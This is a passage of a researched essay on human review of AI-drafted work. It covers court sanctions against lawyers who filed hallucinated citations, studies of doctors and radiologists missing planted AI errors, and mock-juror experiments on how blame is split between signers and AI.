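Read literally, the rule would require five people to look up the same eleven cases, which would waste the client's money. A court needs one thorough check and some way for the other signers to know that it happened. Robinson's complaint about the lawyers' "collective failure to devise a system of checking their filings" points towards this more practical standard. But she also said each signer had a personal duty to make a reasonable inquiry, and it is unclear whether a signed checklist from a colleague would satisfy her.

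If the signer does not find the errors, someone else has to. The judge in *Mavy* spent time on Bam's citations that she would otherwise have spent on whether Mavy qualified for benefits. Opposing lawyers also have to check, and courts have begun to criticise those who don't. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that in *Noland* the court fined one lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations, but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the problem.

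The same article describes a dispute between former partners over custody of a dog. The woman's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The man's lawyer did not notice, and later drafted a proposed court order that cited them as real. The trial court adopted it. The man appealed on the grounds that the court had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but ruled that he had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

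This outcome is hard to defend as fair to the client. It is also awkward for the courts, because a judge had approved the same fake cases. In *Mavy*, government lawyers replied to Bam's brief without mentioning any of the three fake cases she had cited. Evidently, trained people often skip a check that would take them minutes. That makes the signers look careless, as the courts say, but it also suggests that carelessness is common and that firms should plan for it.

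Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a "slippery slope". He has a point, because the lawyer who signs a brief makes a promise about it that the opposing lawyer does not.

### What the number of cases shows

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not try to count every false citation in court filings. By 17 November 2026 the total had passed 2,000 decisions, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and most of them involved people representing themselves.

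Some judges read the growing number of cases as proof that fines do not work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama federal court wrote that if fines and public reprimands "were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite". It disqualified the lawyers from the case instead. The judge in *Mavy* called the point "well-taken".

The conclusion does not follow, because the count would rise even if each lawyer were becoming more careful. More people now use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students working at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers look harder for invented cases than they did in 2023. Decisions also come months after the mistakes. Lexos's lawyers filed their briefs in July 2025 and Robinson ruled in February 2026, so even if a fine changed behaviour overnight,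 the effect would take months to appear in the database.

The count also includes people without lawyers, which makes it even less informative about signers. Rule 11 applies to them, but they have no licence to lose and are unlikely to read about other people's sanctions. To study lawyers, a researcher at Stanford CIS excluded people without lawyers from a sample of American cases taken from Charlotin's data, and warned that the sample became outdated almost immediately.

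The database has not grown steadily. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026, an increase of about five a day. If the November total was only slightly above 2,000, the rate since May has been closer to three a day. A slowdown would not prove that fines had started to work, because Charlotin may have added older cases in some months, or courts may have stopped writing about a familiar problem.

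A better measure would be the proportion of AI-assisted filings that contain false citations, before and after lawyers learned about the penalties. This can't be calculated from the database, because nobody records how many AI-assisted filings have no false citations. Individual cases are suggestive at most. Bam knew that courts were cracking down and still did not check. Fines cannot deter someone who doesn't know he is taking a risk, and Seth said he had not understood the risk of hallucinations.

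### Errors that a search will not find

The argument that checking is easy is strongest for invented cases and quotations, and weaker for a real case that the AI has misread. Seth's brief cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to show that courts may admit expert opinions based on a partly wrong reading of a patent. The case exists, it concerns patents, and part of it discusses how to treat disputed expert evidence. But in a footnote, the court approved the exclusion of an expert's opinion because it rested on the wrong reading of the patent, so on this point the case helped Overstock.

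A database search would have confirmed that *Liquid Dynamics* was real, but would not have shown that it undermined the argument. Somebody had to read the decision, including its footnotes, and understand why one dispute about the expert evidence differed from the other. A patent lawyer could do this fairly quickly, but a local lawyer with no background in patents might read the same pages and miss the problem.

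A careful reader of Seth's brief would have had plenty of warning. Nine of the eleven problems on Robinson's list included a wrong citation or quotation that a search could have exposed, including the invented quotation from *Liquid Dynamics*. A lawyer who found two or three of these would have stopped trusting the rest. The other two problems were real cases that did not support the argument.

As AI tools improve, they will probably invent fewer cases, and signers will lose the warning that invented cases provide. A brief with one misread case among 40 good citations is better than Seth's brief, but its error is much harder to find.

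Judges can also reasonably disagree about what counts as a misreading. The judge in *Mavy* studied all 19 of Bam's citations and still counted the acceptable ones as "5 to 7", because she thought some were arguably right. There is no such difficulty in deciding whether a case exists. A rule that punished every debatable description of a case would also punish a lot of ordinary advocacy.

Simple checks can also make a misreading harder to spot. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which one side complained about fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer responsible admitted revising the brief with AI and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks, the only part of the problem that a search could catch, but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

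An argument that the AI left out is even harder to notice. Hicks warns that AI's mistakes include arguments that "quietly hurt the client". Rule 11 mainly governs what a filing says, so a brief can omit the client's best point and still comply. Opposing lawyers have no reason to mention the omission, and the judge may never think of it. The client could sue for negligence, but would have to discover the missing argument and show that it would have changed the result.

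Sanctions orders are therefore a biased sample of what goes wrong when lawyers sign AI drafts. They mostly involve errors that are easy to find, because those are the errors that opponents and judges do find. Nearly all of the sanctioned signers could have caught their mistakes, but the same may not be true of signers whose errors have never come to light.

If every case and quotation in Seth's brief had been real, and its only fault had been misreading *Liquid Dynamics*, a judge might well have excused Cooper. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and Cooper, a general practitioner, would have received the brief on the day it was due from patent lawyers who knew far more about the subject. But Robinson wrote that lawyers must also confirm that cases "stand for the propositions for which they are cited", and another judge could have quoted that sentence and fined Cooper. The term "moral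 crumple zone" would then have started to fit. The courts would reply that he could have refused to sign until a second patent lawyer had read the cases. That is true, but a local lawyer who did this regularly would probably lose the work to one who didn't.

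## Doctors who approve AI drafts, and how many errors they miss

Court orders cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in an AI system's output and counting how many the reviewers miss. Several teams have done this with doctors, mostly using errors that a quick search would not expose.

### Four errors in eighteen messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to help with the messages patients send their doctors through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and the doctor can edit it, discard it or send it as it is.

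Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies, one a possible blood clot and the other diabetic ketoacidosis in a child.

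Epocrates reported that between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix each error. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor fixed all four. For each error, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others edited the message but left the error in.

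Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening lack of insulin that can start with vomiting and stomach pain, like a stomach virus. The child had textbook signs of it, but the AI drafted general advice about stomach viruses, which could be accurate but still wrong for this child. To catch the error, a doctor had to read the message as if there were no draft, realise that the symptoms fitted a more dangerous illness, and tell the family to get urgent care. Only five of the 20 doctors caught it. Primary care doctors learn to recognise this illness, so the other 15 probably didn't miss it for lack of knowledge.

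Afterwards, 90% of the 20 doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen of the doctors had sent at least one error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because many of the drafts were sound.

The experiment included only 20 doctors, so 15 misses are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The doctors may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer, or more care because researchers were watching. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment did not measure how many of these mistakes the same doctors would have made when writing the replies themselves.

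Clinicians seem choosier in real clinics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 clinicians at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. In live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them.

Doctors sometimes catch the kind of error that most of Biro's participants missed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply about adjusting her diet. The doctor replaced it with one asking whether she might be pregnant.

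But Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that the tool wouldn't help much if doctors had to edit 30% or more of a draft.

### Radiologists who saw wrong advice

Experiments with scans can show more directly how wrong advice changes a doctor's judgement, because the same doctor can read the same scan with and without AI. In a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, six radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was without AI, the second was with AI advice, and the third added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced that advice.

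The AI rated each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of its ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw a shifted rating before deciding agreed with it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it only after making their own assessment, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases. The changed answers are stronger evidence that the AI misled them, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse and a radiologist who agreed with a wrong rating from the start might have made the same mistake alone.

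Researchers have compared readers by experience in two other experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there.

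| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced readers | Most experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2026 | Followed a wrong rating that they saw first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Mammograms, 2023 | Rated mammograms correctly | Fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the advice was wrong | Fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the advice was wrong |
| Brain scans, 2025 | Rated a scan as unremarkable despite a false AI finding | 23.3%, compared with 63.3% without AI | 63.3%, the same as without AI |

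Experience helped in all three experiments, but it gave full protection only in the brain scan study. The groups were tiny. Pesapane's study had two radiologists at each level, so the gap between 41.7% and 30.0% is only seven readings out of 60. Both mammogram experiments used far more wrong advice than a real product would give, so they show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does in practice.

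The AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these without AI, but only 39% with it.

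False alarms did much less damage. When the tool marked a suspicious area on a healthy scan, readers were better at clearing the scan than they had been without AI. Readers can examine and reject a wrong mark, but nothing alerts them to a missing one, just as nothing in a legal brief alerts its reader to a missing authority.

Radiologists now also receive whole draft reports, and they can find many errors in a report when that is their only task. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked up reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted. They logged almost no errors in clean reports, an average of 1.3 in reports with one or two planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A count of missed errors can therefore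 overstate the harm to patients.

Approving a report is a different task from hunting for errors, and there is less evidence on how well doctors do it. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot in which three radiologists edited simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three planted errors. Three readers are too few to establish how often radiologists miss such errors.

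Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that AI drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient in live use at one radiology practice, with no loss of accuracy. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found no errors in 97.4% of the sentences in AI-generated reports and 97.7% of those in their colleagues' reports.

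Reviewers may check less carefully as they get used to good drafts. Five radiologists who read 756 chest X-rays approved a growing share of AI reports without changes, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers took this as growing confidence, which is good only if the drafts were accurate enough to justify it.

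### Three reasons for a missed error

A doctor can miss an error by not checking the draft, by checking it but deferring to the AI, or by not knowing enough to recognise the error. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hospitals that only tell doctors to be careful are assuming that every missed error comes from not checking.

Biro's doctors probably sent many of the drafts with a misspelled medicine name because they didn't look. The remedy is to give doctors enough time to read, which in practice means fewer drafts per doctor. The software could also show the patient's message first and reveal the draft only after the doctor has read it. To find out whether doctors are reading, a hospital could occasionally plant an error, as Biro did, and remove it before the message reaches a patient. Medical training would do little for doctors who have the knowledge to answer a patient's question but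 haven't read it.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane argues that AI made the readers in Taib's study look less carefully. When they read the cancers that the AI had missed, detection fell by almost half, while their eyes settled on only slightly fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This average cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour, but such a small change suggests that some readers saw it and dismissed it.

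Deference is clearest in the radiologists who gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one, but it can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate change of mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a rating after seeing the AI's output. Some said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the tool's purpose, while others said they trusted it more than their own judgement.

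Doctors also defer to people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Doctors can even be more sceptical of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two readers was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague.

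Pesapane recommends that doctors form their own view before opening the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. His experiment suggests the protection is weak, because radiologists who did this still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in a third of cases. But if doctors also write down their first view, the hospital can at least see when they abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's output.

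The heatmaps looked more promising, since they roughly halved both kinds of error. But the radiologists always used them in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In an earlier study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

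Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped.

Extra time and independence do not help a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge. A doctor who has not heard that vaccination guidance has changed can read an outdated reply slowly and sceptically and still approve it. The remedy is to give the reviewer the missing information or send the draft to someone who has it.

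Sometimes an individual reviewer cannot know how often a system errs. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors encounter such a system one patient at a time, so only an organisation with data on many patients could have measured this.

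A doctor blamed for relying on that model would be a moral crumple zone. The term fits a doctor who sent the stomach virus reply less well, because that doctor knew enough to see the error and was free to rewrite the message. It would fit better if the doctor had a hundred other messages to answer that evening.

### Whether working with AI erodes skill

A reviewer's knowledge can also fade through lack of use, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that flags possible growths on the video, but doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Doctors working without the tool found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% in the three months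 afterwards (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou is cautious about blaming the AI because the patients before and after were different, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. But the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have gone up rather than down. The doctors found about as many *advanced* adenomas as before, so it is unclear how much the decline mattered for patients.

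A stronger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after the researchers took it away, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the tool, but showed no clear gain or loss once it was gone.

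The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That is only partly reassuring for signers, because hospitals normally keep the AI they buy, so signers have to catch its mistakes while still in the habit of relying on it.

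Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. This is evidence against the concern that trainees might lose more than veterans because they could fail to acquire the skill at all.

The colonoscopy results may not carry over to AI drafts. A flag on a video shows the trainee where to look, and the trainee can immediately see whether there is a polyp. A draft supplies the conclusion, so a trainee who approves it may get little practice in reaching one. The colonoscopy studies cannot show whether this harms future signers. The sensible precaution is to have trainees write some reports and replies without AI, and to test them without it before anyone relies on their signature.

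### When the AI is better than its reviewer

All of this assumes that the doctor is more reliable than the AI, which is often no longer true. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now several generations old, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better by copying its answers, and the trial did not establish why they failed to benefit from them.

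Doctors can also do better with AI than without it, as they did in a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which each mammogram is read twice. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI.

The Swedish result is compatible with Taib's experiment. Patients can benefit overall from a tool that finds many extra cancers, even if radiologists do worse on the few it misses. But those few are the most likely to lead to complaints. A woman whose cancer the AI missed has little reason to care that the programme found more cancers in total. Her tumour may be plain to see on a scan that a radiologist signed off as normal, and the radiologist might well have found it without the AI.

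## How jurors and other observers divide blame between a person and an AI

A patient who sues over a missed tumour has to persuade a jury that the radiologist was careless. Too few malpractice cases involving AI have gone to trial to show how juries react, so researchers write short fictional cases, called vignettes, and ask members of the public to judge them. By changing only one detail between versions, they can measure how much the AI's role changes the blame people put on the doctor.

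### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published one of these experiments in NEJM AI in 2025. Each of 1,334 American adults read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided against the radiologist in each of five versions of the story.

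| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and participants learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every version of the case, but the share siding against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points when an AI had caught the brain bleed. Some of that increase is fair, because a radiologist who overrode a correct warning had a better chance of preventing the harm than one who never received it.

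Hindsight was a problem for radiologists long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. The defence can reply that the expert who pointed it out already knew where to look, but it can't say that about an AI that flagged the scan before anyone knew what would happen to the patient.

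Radiologists benefited much less when the AI also missed the bleed than patients did when the AI caught it. When the AI missed it too, the share of people siding against the radiologist fell by only six percentage points, which could easily be chance. With about 130 people per version, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest reduction in blame, but it gives radiologists little reason to expect one. This matters because AI can contribute to a radiologist's miss, as it did in Taib's experiment.

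Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist a lot in the brain bleed story. In the lung cancer story it made a difference of only six or seven points, which could be chance. Bernstein's explanation is that people "often fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic" and become more sympathetic once they know that AI makes mistakes (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

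This makes sense for an AI whose alarms are wrong half the time, but less so for one whose all-clears are wrong only 1% of the time, which sounds very reliable. In that case, participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good system missed it. If so, they probably gave the 1% figure too much weight, because where only one scan in a hundred shows a bleed, software that cleared every scan without looking at it would also be wrong 1% of the time.

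### Why a second look helps in court

In a March 2026 study in Nature Health, the same group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a blood-thinning drug, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

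In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient.

The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times, so participants were giving credit for the procedure itself. There is a good case for this, because negligence depends on how much care someone took, and a careful person can still get the wrong answer. A radiologist who forms an independent view and then reconsiders it has taken more care than one who looks once.

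But the experiment does not show that double reading finds more disease. Testing that would require radiologists to read the same scans under different workflows, a design that AJMC (2026) describes. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection and get it even if no patient benefited. Real jurors would learn about the second reading from the hospital's records, where a "read twice" entry could look the same whether that reading took five minutes or five seconds.

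It is also unclear which part of the procedure influenced people. The radiologist in the second version looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. If people were responding to the independent opinion, a hospital might get most of the legal benefit without paying for a second full reading. The medical benefit would probably be smaller, judging by Pesapane's experiment.

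Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries about the lesson radiologists will draw from the first result. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says disagreeing with AI is too risky, because if you turn out to be wrong "this will be used against you".

Suppose an AI raises 100 alarms and half of them are false. A radiologist who overrides 46 of them, 45 correctly and one wrongly, spares 45 healthy people further tests. Those 45 have no reason to go to court, but the one patient whose bleed was missed may sue. A radiologist who never overrides the AI avoids that lawsuit but sends all 50 healthy people for follow-up. Baird points out that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone. That radiologist's approval is also nominal, because it doesn't filter out any false alarms.

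Neither experiment observed radiologists at work, so they can't show how often fear of a lawsuit actually changes a reading.

### Agreeing with the AI as a defence

The pattern is similar for treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany.

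In the study's scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer is harmed after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's usual AI system and given either the standard dose or a non-standard one. The 1,202 Americans in the final analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
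|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the doctor's average rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. These differences are small, and the average rating was above the midpoint in all four versions. Still, the AI's support affected the rating at least as much as following normal medical practice did. The lowest-rated doctor had gone against the AI's advice and given a nonstandard dose.

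Court-appointed experts strongly influence malpractice cases in Germany, so Tacconelli and colleagues gave the same story to German doctors, 248 of whom remained in the analysis. These doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they too judged the doctor who accepted the AI's standard recommendation more favorably (6.03) than the one who rejected it (5.31).

The researchers conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, which is good if the AI is usually right. But a rule that makes agreeing with the AI safer than disagreeing also weakens the reason for having a doctor review its advice.

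### Whether the person or the machine takes the blame

In all these stories, only the doctor was on trial. Other researchers have let participants divide blame between a person and a machine, starting with self-driving cars.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. They rated a machine main driver's blame at 68 out of 100 if the backup was also a machine, but 57 if the backup was human.

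Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite, with participants blaming machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But each driver was alone, with nobody to share the blame. The two results are compatible if people judge machines harshly only when no person has also failed. In signed work, the AI usually makes the error and the signer fails to correct it, so the blame can be shared.

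*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about office work rather than driving, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a team of either two employees or an employee and an AI that had made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial information. Without being told which member was responsible, they divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

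In every study, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. The increase ranged from 7 to about 14 points, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, a small to fairly large effect. Even for a minor mistake, putting the wrong file numbers on applications, participants gave the employee 65 points if the teammate was an AI and 54 if it was a colleague. The increase also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else.

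Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because an employee seems freer than an AI to choose what to do. In the study that tested this explanation, differences in perceived freedom statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers measured those perceptions but did not change them experimentally, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also did not register their plans in advance, a step that would have made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

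They argue that the correct answer was to split responsibility evenly, because the story gave no reason to blame either member. This is not obviously right, since many people would say that an employee should answer for a tool in a way they need not answer for a colleague, especially if they can overrule the tool. Even in the file number story, participants assigned the AI about a third of the responsibility.

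The more serious problem for studying moral crumple zones is that the scale let participants divide blame only between the employee and the AI. They could not blame the bank that set up the team or the company that built the AI, so these studies cannot show whether the employee absorbed blame that belonged to either.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed an attention check in both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

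In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the user or the victim rather than giving it all to the company. This did not always mean blaming the user or victim more relative to the company. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then removed the AI's share and raised the other three proportionally to 12%, 47% and 41%.

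Another changed them to 25%, 30% and 45%, so the company's share fell once its software was no longer part of the case. In 26 of 95 answers, the user or the victim received more blame than scaling up the shares would explain. That is better evidence of misplaced blame than the 71, and it suggests a real problem in a minority of answers. A professional who relies on AI would be in the user's position, though a leaked manuscript is quite different from a signed diagnosis.

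### Whether observers care what the person could have done

Whether any of this creates moral crumple zones depends on how much control the person had. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing whether observers take that control into account.

In one study, 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been paying attention, in others the driver had chosen to browse podcasts or read the news, and in others the driver's mind had wandered to dinner or a holiday.

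Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more on a 100-point scale. They did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. It made no clear difference whether the driver had picked up a distraction or merely drifted off.

This is some evidence that observers ignore a person's limited control, but participants may instead have blamed the drivers for *becoming* unable to respond, since watching the road was their job, as it was Vasquez's. In a fairer test, somebody else's decision would limit the person's control. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that a doctor had 20 drafts to approve that day, and the other half that the hospital had raised the number to 60. None of these experiments did anything like this, so they don't show how jurors would treat a signer whose employer allowed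 ten minutes for a three-hour check.

People also judge their own responsibility, and those judgments do not always match how much control they had. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. An AI left each group with six, four, two or only one possible action. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

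Afterwards, people who'd had only one option felt less responsible for that crash than everyone else. The effect was large, with the number of options accounting for more than a third of the variation in people's ranked answers. But having six options rather than two made no significant difference. People with only one option did not shift responsibility to the developer, whose ratings were about the same in every group.

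Having two options was enough to make people feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". "Approve" and "reject" buttons could make a doctor feel responsible for a draft they had no time to read, and the doctor might then not think to ask who set the workload.

The experiment also had an awkward result for supporters of human oversight, because the safest design left people almost nothing to decide. Participants given one option made better decisions than the other groups, since the simulated AI always left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies. Those given two options did no better than those given six. However, the participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, and real systems are not always right.

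### From first reactions to verdicts

After reading a vignette that takes a few minutes, 73% of individuals sided against a radiologist, but this does not mean that such a radiologist would lose 73% of trials. Jurors in a real malpractice trial hear experts from both sides explain what a competent doctor would have done, and then have to argue with one another. The German doctors' answers suggest that expertise would not remove the preference for agreeing with AI, but those doctors also read a short story, not a full medical record.

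Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Jurors' reactions can still matter, since a hospital's lawyers will offer more money if they expect to lose at trial. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the Nature Health study, told Penn State that this kind of information could help a hospital decide whether to settle.

The strongest evidence is that observers blame a person more for overriding an AI that turns out to be right. Experiments using two different stories about missed diagnoses found this, and the chemotherapy experiments are consistent with it. There is weaker but still useful evidence that a person working with an AI takes blame that a human colleague would have shared. The experiments did not test whether jurors punish signers who had no real chance of finding the error.

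A radiologist worried about being sued has reason to agree with the AI when in doubt, and to record two readings when disagreeing with it. A mock jury cannot determine whether patients would be better off if radiologists did this.

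## Insurance doctors who signed claim denials in bulk

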